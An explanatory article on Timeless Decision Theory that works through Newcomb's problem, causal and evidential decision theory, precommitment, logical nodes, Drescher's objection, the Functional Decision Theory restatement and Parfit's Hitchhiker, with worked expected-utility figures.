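# Timeless Decision Theory: Parfit's Hitchhiker, the counterfactual mugging, and how an agent's choices affect whom it meets

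## Decisions that other people predict

Timeless Decision Theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, announced it in 2009 and described it at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person or a program. TDT's central rule is that an agent should choose as if it were determining the result of the computation it runs, including wherever else somebody runs or predicts that computation.

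For most choices the rule makes no difference. It matters when someone forecasts what the agent will do and acts on that forecast before the agent chooses, as a lender does when deciding whether to make a loan. In this literature, a predictor is anyone who acts on a forecast of the agent's choice that is better than chance. Two older theories give conflicting advice to an agent who knows that a predictor has already acted, and TDT grew out of dissatisfaction with both.

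### Expected utility and the word "if"

Both of the older theories start from expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. To find the expected utility of an act, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. She should choose the act with the highest total.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She assigns a utility of 1 to studying and passing, −8 to studying and failing, 5 to passing without study and −2 to failing without study. She thinks she will pass with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study.

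Studying has the higher expected utility only because the probability of passing differs between the two acts. If she had used the same probability for both, not studying would have scored higher, since at any given chance of passing she would rather not have studied. But what does it mean for a pass to have probability 0.9 *if* she studies?

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the value of studying depends on the probability the student would give to a pass on learning that she had studied. The best act is the one she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. Under causal decision theory (CDT), only the difference that studying makes to the result counts, and the best act is the one whose physical effects she expects to be best. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) gives a formula for each rule. An EDT agent picks the act *a* with the highest E(U | A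 = *a*), the average utility in the cases where agents do *a*. A CDT agent picks the act with the highest E(U(*a*)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to *a* without changing anything that the act does not influence.

The two readings agree about the exam, because studying is evidence of a pass only by helping to cause one. They disagree when an act is a symptom of something bad but not a cause of it. Suppose a woman believes that a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and that smoking itself is harmless. In the textbook's version, she gives smoking a utility of 1 and cancer −10, and puts the chance of cancer at 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. Under EDT, smoking scores −7 and abstaining −2, so she abstains. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1 whatever the probability of the gene, because smoking doesn't affect whether she has it. Most people find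 CDT's answer the sensible one here, since abstaining would spare her evidence that she will get cancer without making cancer any less likely.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, the best-known case in which the two theories conflict, seems to many people to favour EDT. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

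An agent stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Nothing can now change the contents, and she knows all this.

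| | He expected one box | He expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent takes both boxes. Let *q* be the probability that the million is in the opaque box. Her choice cannot affect *q*, so one box is worth $1,000,000*q* and two boxes are worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. She does not need to know *q*, because two-boxing beats one-boxing by $1,000 in each column of the table. Decision theorists therefore say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.

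An EDT agent takes one box. Suppose she is 95 per cent confident that the predictor is right. Given that she one-boxes, the million is there with probability 0.95, so the expected value is $950,000. Given that she two-boxes, it is there with probability 0.05, so the expected value is $1,001,000 × 0.05 + $1,000 × 0.95 = $51,000. With these payoffs, and a predictor equally accurate for both kinds of chooser, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent, which is barely better than chance.

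Two-boxers ask us to imagine that the agent has a friend who can see into the opaque box and wishes her well. Whether the box is empty or full, the friend will want her to take both boxes. Since the agent already knows this, she has no reason to wait for the advice. One-boxers point out that most people who took one box left with a million, while most who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, the one-boxers were lucky in the boxes they were offered, and the predictor rewards irrational people.

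*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) rejects the charge. The predictor responds only to what he expects the agent to decide, whatever her reasons, so she gets the million if she predictably takes one box. This reply shows that the problem has no hidden bias against one style of reasoning, but it does not yet show that an agent already facing the boxes should leave $1,000 behind.

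Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. Nozick remarked in 1969 that people "seem to divide almost evenly", each half thinking the other silly. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0 per cent chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one, according to Wikipedia's *Newcomb's problem*. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, blames the vagueness of the story. He describes predictors who use ordinary statistical patterns and are moderately successful, and argues that anyone who pictures such a set-up in detail will see that two-boxing is right. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, who in his view would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. The agent could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation, and the simulation's choice does cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal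 concludes that even CDT then recommends taking one box.

### Binding oneself in advance

Suppose the CDT agent hears about the boxes a week early, before the predictor has studied her, and someone offers her an enforceable contract to take only the opaque box. Will she sign it?

She will sign, and she will even pay to do so. If she signs, the predictor will probably discover it and fill the box, so at 95 per cent accuracy she expects $950,000. If she does not sign, she knows she will take both boxes when the day comes. The predictor will probably foresee this, so she expects $51,000. The contract is therefore worth up to $899,000 to her. EDT gives the same figures, but she reaches them by causal reasoning alone, because signing today influences tomorrow's forecast. Once the forecast has been made, the contract can only cost her $1,000, so she will refuse it.

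Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to an act one might not choose when the time comes. It requires some means, such as a contract or, for a program, a change to its own code. Yudkowsky and Soares use precommitment to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the similar smoking case. A CDT agent would refuse to make a binding promise never to smoke, no matter when she was offered the chance, because no promise removes a gene. What she is going to do can influence the predictor's forecast but not the gene. Any theory that treats the two cases alike fails to account for this difference.

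The CDT agent also has the defect of not being *dynamically consistent*. An agent is dynamically consistent if the choices she makes when the time comes are the ones she would earlier have picked for herself in that situation. On Monday the CDT agent wants herself to take one box on Friday, but on Friday she wants to take two, although she still cares only about money and nothing has surprised her in between.

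A decision theory has *reflective consistency* if its followers would not choose to replace it with another. CDT fails this test too, because an agent who foresees that her later self will act against her present wishes has a reason to change the rule her later self will use. According to Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, followers of CDT and of EDT would both choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems if they could.

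Soares and Fallenstein (2014) show in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a CDT agent who can rewrite herself will fix only some of her faults. If she uses CDT to choose how to rewrite herself on Monday, she will do well against predictors who study her from then on, because the rewrite causes them to predict differently. But if a predictor copied her program on Sunday, nothing she does on Monday can affect that copy. She therefore sees no gain in becoming someone who would one-box for him, and she keeps taking both of his boxes.

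Defenders of CDT can concede a good deal and still deny that these failures count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, meaning a standing tendency to choose that way in that situation, but irrational to actually one-box. On this view, an agent who two-boxes prepared badly but chose rationally. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004, about a different set of cases, that a rule is not at fault for disasters that befall only agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replied that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that philosophers should reject it. If the inability to bind oneself is bad luck, CDT can be correct even though agents who follow it end up poorer. TDT starts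 from the opposite idea, that a good rule should lead an agent to the choice she would have bound herself to, without needing a contract.

### Acts and policies

Updating means revising one's probabilities based on what one observes. A man who thinks rain is unlikely looks outside, sees black clouds, changes his mind, and takes an umbrella. He chose an act given what he knew after looking, but he could have chosen a policy beforehand. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation he might face, such as taking an umbrella if it is cloudy and leaving it at home if it is clear. With two possible skies and two possible acts, he has four policies to choose from, and the best one prescribes for each sky the same act he would have chosen after looking.

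Judging acts and judging policies lead to the same choice when an agent is responding to the weather, because the weather does not depend on what he would do about it. They can lead to different choices when someone predicts what he will do. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded man only if he expects the man to pay him afterwards. Once the man is safe, paying only loses him money, but a policy of paying if rescued gets him out of the desert.

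Soares and Fallenstein argue that the policy is the right thing to judge. An agent who selects policies loses nothing by doing so, because she can always select one that responds to each observation as an updating agent would, while an updating agent can't imitate her in the same way. They call a theory "updateless" if the agent picks her policy before taking account of what she has observed, and then does what it prescribes for her situation. The argument is sound if the agent judges from that earlier standpoint. When she acts, however, she knows more, and it is fair to ask why she should still be guided by possibilities she has since ruled out, a question on which theories in the TDT family disagree.

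### From Nozick to Functional Decision Theory

Nozick learned of Newcomb's puzzle from a mathematician friend, David Kruskal, at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). His 1969 article on it set off what the *Journal of Philosophy* called "Newcombmania". In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the distinction between causal and evidential decision theories, building on an idea of Robert Stalnaker's. In the 1980s two philosophers asked what follows when other people can see how someone is disposed to choose. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. David Gauthier went further in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, the acts that express it are rational too. Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) discussed Newcomb's problem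 and related problems, and Yudkowsky drew on it.

Yudkowsky announced his own theory, TDT, in July 2009 in a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. He said that writing it up would take a long series of posts and was not his highest priority. The computer engineer Wei Dai saw little hope that the theory would appear soon, so he published an alternative that August in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. It became Updateless Decision Theory (UDT), under which an agent follows the policy that looks best before it has learned anything about its situation. Yudkowsky posted a summary of his theory's ingredients six days after Dai's post, and his paper followed in 2010. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, the version of UDT in which the agent compares whole policies dates from February 2010. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached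 one of TDT's main ideas independently.

Functional Decision Theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2017, succeeded TDT. An FDT agent asks which output of her decision function would be best. According to LessWrong's *Timeless decision theory*, they invited Dai to join them, but he declined because he had meant UDT to be closer to EDT than their causal treatment was. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) then presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

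Much of the later argument is therefore directed at FDT. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* is the report he wrote on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as a referee for a philosophy journal. He published it partly to explain why he thinks their account is wrong. Such criticism also applies to TDT where the two theories agree. Under both, an agent should reason as if a competent forecast of her decision depended on the decision itself. They can differ on updating. A TDT agent updates on her observations before she calculates, a UDT agent does not, and the 2017 paper left the question open for FDT. An objection to ignoring what one has seen therefore applies to UDT, and to FDT in its updateless form, but not to TDT.

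## How Timeless Decision Theory chooses in Newcomb's problem

A TDT agent and a CDT agent can agree about everything in the room with the two boxes and still choose differently, because they disagree about what else would be different if they made the other choice. Either can represent its reasoning with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which others. Yudkowsky argues that ordinary causal graphs are incomplete even when nobody is making a decision, and TDT's answer to Newcomb's problem follows from how he completes them.

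### Two calculators with the same sum

Suppose a factory on Earth builds two calculators, sets both to compute 123 × 456, and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. An engineer inspects every part of both before they leave, but she has not done the multiplication, so she does not know what either screen will show. If she then learns that the screen on Mars shows 56,088, she can conclude that the screen on Venus does too.

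Yudkowsky used this example in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, his August 2009 summary of the theory, because it conflicts with a standard rule of causal graphs. The rule applies when neither of two variables causes the other, and someone knows all their common causes but has seen none of their common effects. She should then learn nothing about one variable by observing the other. For example, if a clerk photocopies a letter and posts one copy to Mars and one to Venus, a person who has never read the letter can learn about one copy from the other, but a person who has read the original can learn nothing more from either. The engineer is like the second person, since she has seen everything that could physically influence the two screens, yet she can still learn about one screen from the other.

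Yudkowsky's 2010 paper gives a numerical example of the conflict. One calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune both compute 678 × 987, and a reliable source has said that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. Someone who has not worked it out might give each answer a probability of 0.5. If her graph contained only physical variables, the two screens would be independent, and she would give a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to both of them showing 669,186. She would also have to give a probability of 0.5 to two working calculators disagreeing about a multiplication, and she would pay for a bet that they will.

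He adds a logical node, a variable that stands for the still unknown result of a computation, and draws an arrow from it to each screen. Seeing one screen is evidence about the logical node, and so changes what to expect of the other screen. This also works when calculators can be faulty. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, the most likely explanation is that the result is 56,088 and the third calculator made an error.

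The node represents a person's ignorance of what follows from facts she already has. Someone who instantly knew every consequence of her beliefs would not need it. Using the node does not require the product of two numbers to exist somewhere in space and physically affect the screens.

### The graph for Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky turns Newcomb's problem into a case of this kind by imagining an agent called Andy whose mind runs on a computer, so that a predictor can copy him exactly. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings, runs the copy to see which boxes it takes, and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty accordingly. At 8 a.m. Andy himself chooses. Even an observer who had inspected Andy completely at 7 a.m. might not know what he would choose, but she would expect him and the copy to make the same choice.

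Her graph therefore needs a logical node for the output of Andy's decision computation. Arrows run from this node to Andy's act at 8 a.m. and to the copy's choice. Another arrow runs from the copy's choice to the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the act together determine what Andy is paid. Andy's state at 7 a.m. also has arrows to the act and to the copy's choice, because it is why both carry out this computation and not another. No arrow runs from the act to the box, and causal decision theorists would leave that arrow out too.

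The predictor doesn't need to run an exact copy of Andy. When a schoolteacher told the young Gauss to add the numbers from 1 to 100, Gauss knew the answer was 5,050 without doing the additions, and a predictor may also reach Andy's answer by a shorter route. The predictor might instead simulate Andy in rooms with walls of various colours, find that 999 in 1,000 of the simulated Andys take one box, and conclude that the real one will too. For a forecast that is good but fallible, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the logical node to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. He calls this reasoning somewhat ad hoc.

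A person could accept the whole graph and still take both boxes, since the graph describes only what to expect. But Yudkowsky thinks it makes two-boxing awkward to defend. He describes a causal decision theorist named Bob who has watched the predictor get a thousand games right. When Bob sees the next player take one box, he infers that it contains a million dollars. On his own turn, he treats his act as unconnected with the prediction. He imagines taking one box and finding it empty, although the predictor ran the same computation that Bob is now running. For Yudkowsky, this is like imagining that 678 × 987 comes to one number in Mongolia and another on Neptune. Bob can answer that he is asking two different questions: what other people's acts indicate, and what his own act will cause.

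### The formula

TDT has a definite view of what a chooser should ask. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* the rule takes the form of a single expression, which in ordinary notation is:

argmax<sub>A</sub> Σ<sub>O</sub> U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

Here A is an available act, such as taking one box, O is a possible outcome, such as receiving $1,000, and U(O) is that outcome's utility. Σ<sub>O</sub> means "add up over all the outcomes", and argmax<sub>A</sub> means "return the act with the largest total". P stands for the agent's probabilities, together with the causal graph that organises them. The boxed arrow, □→, means "if the first thing were so, the second would be so". The vertical bar means "given" and is followed by whatever the agent knows about the rest of the world.

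Most of this is the ordinary calculation of expected utility, but "this computation yields A" replaces the causal decision theorist's "I physically do A". The new phrase refers to the calculation in which it occurs. This self-reference doesn't make the calculation circular, because the agent needs only a name for the output, not its value. Computer scientists have also long known how to write programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

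The agent takes two steps to work out what would happen if the computation yielded A. She first conditions on the computation's initial state, taking as given what she knows about her own beliefs, desires and way of deciding before the decision is finished. Her genes and upbringing influence the decision through that state, so once she has conditioned on it, the decision gives her no further evidence about them.

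She then performs counterfactual surgery on the logical node. She sets its value, for instance to "one box", deletes every arrow leading into it, and recalculates everything downstream. Other variables keep their probabilities. She repeats this for "both boxes" and compares the expected payoffs.

Deleting the incoming arrows matters even when nobody is predicting anything. In an example from Gary Drescher, an agent can choose between an act worth 6 and an act worth 7, and she knows that she always picks the best act. If she supposes that she picks the first, she infers that it must be worth at least 7, which contradicts what she knows about it. In his reply, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky explains that a TDT agent avoids this mistake because surgery cuts the link between her output and the reasons for it, so she cannot infer an act's worth from the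 supposition that she chose it.

### Ninety per cent accuracy

Suppose that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. If she sets the logical node to "one box", she takes one box, and the predictor has foreseen this with probability 0.9, so the expected value is 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000. If she sets the node to "both boxes", the predictor has foreseen this and left the opaque box empty with probability 0.9, so the expected value is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. The computation yields "one box" because its expected value is higher.

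A CDT agent with the same graph would intervene on her act instead of the logical node. Her act does not affect the contents of the box, so two-boxing still comes out $1,000 ahead. The result depends on which node the agent treats as the one she can set. *Decision theory*, a LessWrong post from September 2009, describes agents who set a node for their own "innards", which influence both their acts and the prediction. These agents also take one box.

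After doing the calculation, a TDT agent will be fairly sure that the box is full, so she might consider taking the other thousand too. Yudkowsky and Soares say she has to evaluate this idea in the same way as her first choice. If her computation yielded "both boxes", the predictor would probably have foreseen it and the box would probably be empty. Her confidence that the box is full depends on her taking only one box, so she cannot keep that confidence while supposing that she takes two.

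Yudkowsky also argues that CDT gives its followers false expectations. Suppose that the predictor has filled the opaque box in 63 of the last 100 games. A causal agent who relies on this figure thinks that two-boxing gives him a 63 per cent chance of $1,001,000. Suppose also that a third button takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that pays $500 if the opaque box is full. The agent calculates that the bet is worth 0.63 × $500 = $315, so he presses the button. But a good predictor has foreseen that he will take both boxes, so the opaque box is almost certainly empty. The agent can avoid this mistake by forecasting his own choice and lowering his estimate from 63 per cent to nearly zero. But he will then expect to get nothing if he takes only the opaque box, although people who do so usually get $1,000,000.

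A TDT agent's estimates, by contrast, match what she would find if she tried each option "just once for curiosity". A causal decision theorist would propose a different experiment, in which an outside force unknown to the predictor presses the button for him. He would then find that the act makes no difference to what is in the box. Yudkowsky concedes that no observation can settle the matter. Each player makes one choice, and if the player correctly anticipated making it, the result fits every theory's forecast for that choice. The theories differ over what would have happened if the player had chosen differently.

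Many people will still object that the agent cannot change the contents of a box that is already filled. Martin Gardner strengthened the objection in 1974 with a version in which the second box holds a piece of paper with a large number on it. The agent wins the million if the number is prime, and nobody can make a number prime by deciding to. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that in this sense nobody can change her own decision either, since it is the fixed result of a fixed computation. Her deliberation still determines that result, so he proposes that decision theorists talk about determining outcomes instead of changing them.

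### Gloria and the decision-type she would wish for

If a predictor hated the followers of some theory and left their boxes empty whatever they chose, their losses would be no evidence of whether they had chosen well. To separate such cases from Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky defines an agent's decision-type as the sort of choice she makes in a given decision. A problem is *action-determined* if the only facts about the agent that affect the payoff are the acts she has already performed. It is *decision-determined* if the only such facts are what she decides, or would decide, in a decision she does face at some point.

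The choice of whether to press a button that releases $10 is an action-determined problem, and every action-determined problem is also decision-determined. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because its outcome depends on the agent's decision-type both at 7 a.m., when the predictor fills the box, and at 8 a.m., when she chooses. A problem in which the predictor hates a particular theory falls outside both classes. So does the version in Nozick's original article, where the predictor leaves the box empty if he expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. Yudkowsky drops that clause.

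No agent can do better than a CDT agent on action-determined problems. Yudkowsky invents an agent called Gloria to show that an agent could do equally well on the wider class of decision-determined problems. Gloria knows what payoff, or what gamble, goes with each decision-type. She finds the best one and makes the corresponding choice, so she always has the decision-type she would wish to have. In Newcomb's problem with a 90 per cent accurate predictor, she sees that one-boxers have a 90 per cent chance of $1 million and two-boxers have a 90 per cent chance of only $1,000, so she takes one box.

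A CDT agent who heard about the game in advance and could bind himself to taking one box would do as well as Gloria. But she needs neither the warning nor the commitment, so she does better than he does whenever the predictor has moved before the players hear about the game. Gloria can leave the $1,000 behind without believing that her choice changes the past, though a CDT agent called Randy, watching her, might suppose she believes this. She could be a short computer program that reads a table of decision-types and payoffs and picks the best row.

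Her success follows from the way Yudkowsky has defined her, and he claims only that such an agent is possible, not that she is rational. The philosopher James Joyce, whom he quotes, had already defended CDT with a story about two women. Irene refuses the extra thousand and is rich, while Rachel takes it and is not. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the refusing type, but according to Joyce she envies Irene's options without endorsing Irene's choice. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel wishes only that she were someone who takes one box, for whatever reason, and not that she had different genes or a different upbringing. This is a good reply to the suggestion that Rachel is merely unlucky, but it does not show that she would gain anything by refusing now.

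Gloria also starts with a table of how each decision-type fares. A real agent has to work this out, using TDT's graph and formula. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky estimates that the method, correctly set up, handles 95 per cent of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. He excludes games in which each player's choice depends on how the other player's choice depends on it.

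### Chewing gum

TDT and EDT produce the same figures in Newcomb's problem, but Yudkowsky uses a version of the smoking case to show that they are different theories. He replaced smoking with chewing gum because smoking does cause cancer in real life, and readers find it hard to forget this.

A study finds that about nine in ten people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with about one in ten of those who do not. Gum itself protects the throat, but a second study finds a gene, CGTA, that makes people both prone to abscesses and inclined to chew gum.

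| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

An agent following the simplest version of EDT avoids gum, just as she avoided smoking, but a TDT agent chews it. Suppose the TDT agent thinks she has the gene with probability 0.5. The gene is not downstream of her decision computation, so this probability stays the same when she performs surgery on the computation's output. If she chews, her chance of dying is 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%. If she does not, it is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%. Chewing also gives her a lower chance of dying at any other probability of the gene.

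If everyone who read the second study took up gum, chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. Yudkowsky therefore imagines a population in which chewing and the gene stay correlated. People without the gene all run one decision computation, which outputs "avoid gum", and people with it all run another, which outputs "chew gum". The gene affects which computation a person runs but not what that computation outputs, much as a manufacturer can choose which sum a calculator will do but not the answer to that sum.

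Louie, a member of this population, does not know whether he has the gene. If he finds himself deciding to chew, he should conclude that he probably has it, but not that deciding otherwise would have made him healthier. If his computation yielded "avoid gum", everyone else who runs it would avoid gum too. Avoiding gum would then no longer be a sign of good genes, and more of these people would die.

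Conditioning on the initial state gives the same advice more directly. An agent who notices that she has a taste for gum already knows what she could have learned about the gene from her choice. The philosopher Ellery Eells had used such a noticeable urge, or "tickle", to defend EDT. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky accepts that this step works only if the agent can observe what she wants, and that TDT as he had formulated it does not cover an agent who cannot.

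### Which computations depend on one's own?

In all these examples, the person telling the story supplies the graph. A real agent would have to discover it, and TDT includes no general method for doing so. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2009 that machine-learning methods could recover only small causal networks from data, even without logical nodes. Few predictors will be running an exact copy of the agent. She may instead face a forecaster who reasons about her in general terms, or a person who thinks somewhat as she does, and she has to judge whether, and how strongly, their actions depend on her computation. The 2010 paper also doesn't specify how to assign probabilities to unknown results. Yudkowsky writes that "ask a human mathematician" will do for the time being.

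Drescher asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky replied that computation D depends on computation C if supposing that C has a particular output lets us infer something new about D's output. In February 2010, in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Drescher constructed a case in which this definition gives an absurd result and can lead an agent badly wrong.

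Both boxes are now transparent. The predictor uses a perfect simulator to find out whether the agent would take only one box on seeing the million. He also picks a very distant digit of pi and computes whether it is zero. The agent knows which digit he picked but cannot calculate it, so she gives it a 0.1 probability of being zero. He puts the million in the box if she would take only one box or the digit is zero, but not both.

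She sees the million, so she knows that exactly one of the statements is true. Taking one box therefore implies that the digit is not zero, and taking both implies that it is. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit of pi depends on her decision. Suppose that she will also gain a billion dollars if the digit is zero. Under TDT she would take both boxes to make the digit zero, although nobody can change the digits of pi.

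Yudkowsky called this "an unfinished part of the theory" and suggested two fixes. One was to draw a graph showing which mathematical facts make others true. Drescher asked what the arrows in such a graph would mean, given that logical inference runs in both directions.

Yudkowsky preferred the other repair, which was to separate what an agent learns by mathematical reasoning from what she learns by observing the world. She discovered the link between her choice and the digit only by seeing the money, so her graph should show the money as an effect of both. Surgery on the choice then changes the money but not the digit, which is the right answer. Drescher doubted that the distinction would hold up. If a computer proves a theorem and displays the result, it is unclear whether the person at the screen has learned it by reasoning or by observation. The predictor could also simulate the whole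 universe and tell the agent, as a purely mathematical fact, that its laws lead to a million dollars being in the box.

In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky proposed a working rule that once any copy of the agent's computation has finished and affected something physical, everything that follows from it counts as a physical effect. The rule also helps with another puzzle. Suppose a reliable source tells an agent that her choice will match the word on a slip of paper. If the source learned this just by checking both the choice and the paper, the match gives her no control over the paper. The rule gives sensible answers in these two cases, but Yudkowsky admitted that it looked ad hoc, and he had no general principle from which to derive it.

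The agent's computation also has only one output. If it yields "one box", then supposing that it yields "both boxes" is supposing something as impossible as 123 × 456 equalling 56,086. Everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so logic alone cannot determine what the world would be like if the supposition were true. This difficulty is called the problem of logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky accepts that a TDT agent has to imagine impossible worlds, but argues that she does not yet know which ones are impossible, whereas Bob, the causal decision theorist, imagines a world he can already see is impossible. Mathematicians proved that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true, and they counted this as a discovery, even though "2 = 1" also implies the theorem. Their practice suggests that people can reason sensibly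 about suppositions that may be impossible, but it does not provide rules that a program could follow.

The 2010 paper does not contain a complete algorithm. Yudkowsky describes the core of the procedure in words but puts off the formal version, because he wanted to add further steps that the paper does not include. These steps relate to Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, which says that a choice should still look best to someone who has settled on it.

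### The restatement in Functional Decision Theory

Yudkowsky and Soares keep the central idea and describe it in terms of functions. A decision function takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on it, even if the systems have no common history. A calculator invented by people and one invented by aliens would give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down the number on a calculator would have written a different number if the calculator had shown one. If two calculators both happen to be pink, neither's colour depends on the other's. The lesion in the smoking case is likewise only correlated with the agent's choice, while a predictor's forecast depends on her decision function.

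Their formula is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax<sub>a</sub> E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph and x is what she has observed. V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value. The operator "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, stands for surgery. The corresponding formula for CDT uses do(ACT = *a*), which sets the physical act rather than the function's output. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, an FDT agent expects $990,000 from one box and $11,000 from two. The formula treats the observations x as an input to the function, which matters when the agent already knows what the predictor did, as in Parfit's Hitchhiker.

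FDT's assumptions are more explicit than TDT's. The formula works only if someone provides the graph G, which has to show how a change in the function's output would affect everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding such graphs from observation and experiment is "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and that Pearl's framework may be unsuitable for it. They would have liked an operator that takes any mathematical statement, true or false, and returns what the world would be like if it were true, but they did not know how to define one.

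They regard this difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. An FDT agent needs only to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if her function had a different output, which doesn't take a full theory of impossible suppositions. People are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them. This is reassuring in simple cases, where everyone would draw the same graph, but less helpful in a case like Drescher's, where an agent who draws the wrong graph will follow the formula correctly and still try to choose a digit of pi.

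Yudkowsky and Soares found that the agent cannot avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function. Supposing this involves no contradiction, but the predictor is forecasting the function she actually uses. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, she would have to imagine him forecasting as if that function behaved like the other one, which again means supposing that a computation has an output it does not have.

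## Parfit's Hitchhiker

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the agent knows what the predictor did before she chooses, because the driver has already brought her to safety when she decides whether to hand over the money. An EDT agent, who takes one box in Newcomb's problem, keeps the money here, as a CDT agent does. A TDT agent pays, but to reach that answer she needs a rule about facts she has already observed.

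### The traveller and the driver

Derek Parfit described the case in *Reasons and Persons*, with a stranded driver rather than a hitchhiker. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver nearby, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a rescue, but he can pay it only after they reach his home. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what will be worse for him.

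Once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying, so he knows that he will break his promise. The stranger can tell, and leaves him in the desert. He is stranded even though he never made a choice that was worse for him. Parfit observes that the hitchhiker would have done better if he were disposed to keep his promises even when doing so was worse for him.

When Yudkowsky announced TDT in July 2009, he retold Parfit's story with two perfectly selfish people, which rules out the possibility that the driver simply likes trustworthy people. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading tiny, involuntary facial movements. Ekman asks whether the traveller will give him $100 from a cash machine in town. She says yes, he sees that she is lying, and he drives away.

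In Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, the trip costs the driver $20 in food and petrol. He gains $80 by rescuing someone who pays and loses $20 by rescuing someone who does not, so he should make the trip whenever he puts the chance of payment above 20 per cent. Yudkowsky compares travellers to two types of black box, one of which produces $100 when somebody takes it out of the desert. The driver only wants to know which type he is looking at, and needs no opinion about whether the traveller is honest or rational.

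These details answer an objection to Newcomb's problem. A critic may say that people make decisions to get the effects of their acts, so a predictor who responds to the decision itself is as arbitrary as one who pays people to believe that the sky is green. The driver's response isn't arbitrary, because he wants $100 and forecasts the traveller's behaviour for the same reason that a lender forecasts a borrower's.

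Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, adds further conditions to the story. The traveller must care only about getting home and spending as little as possible, not about keeping promises or rewarding her helpers. She must be unable to bind herself to pay, and the driver must be unable to impose a penalty as large as the payment. Without these conditions, paying once she is in town might be her best act by anyone's standards. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, expects some readers to reply that they would pay because they are honest. He accepts this, but asks whether they would still survive if they were selfish and followed what they consider the correct principle of rational choice.

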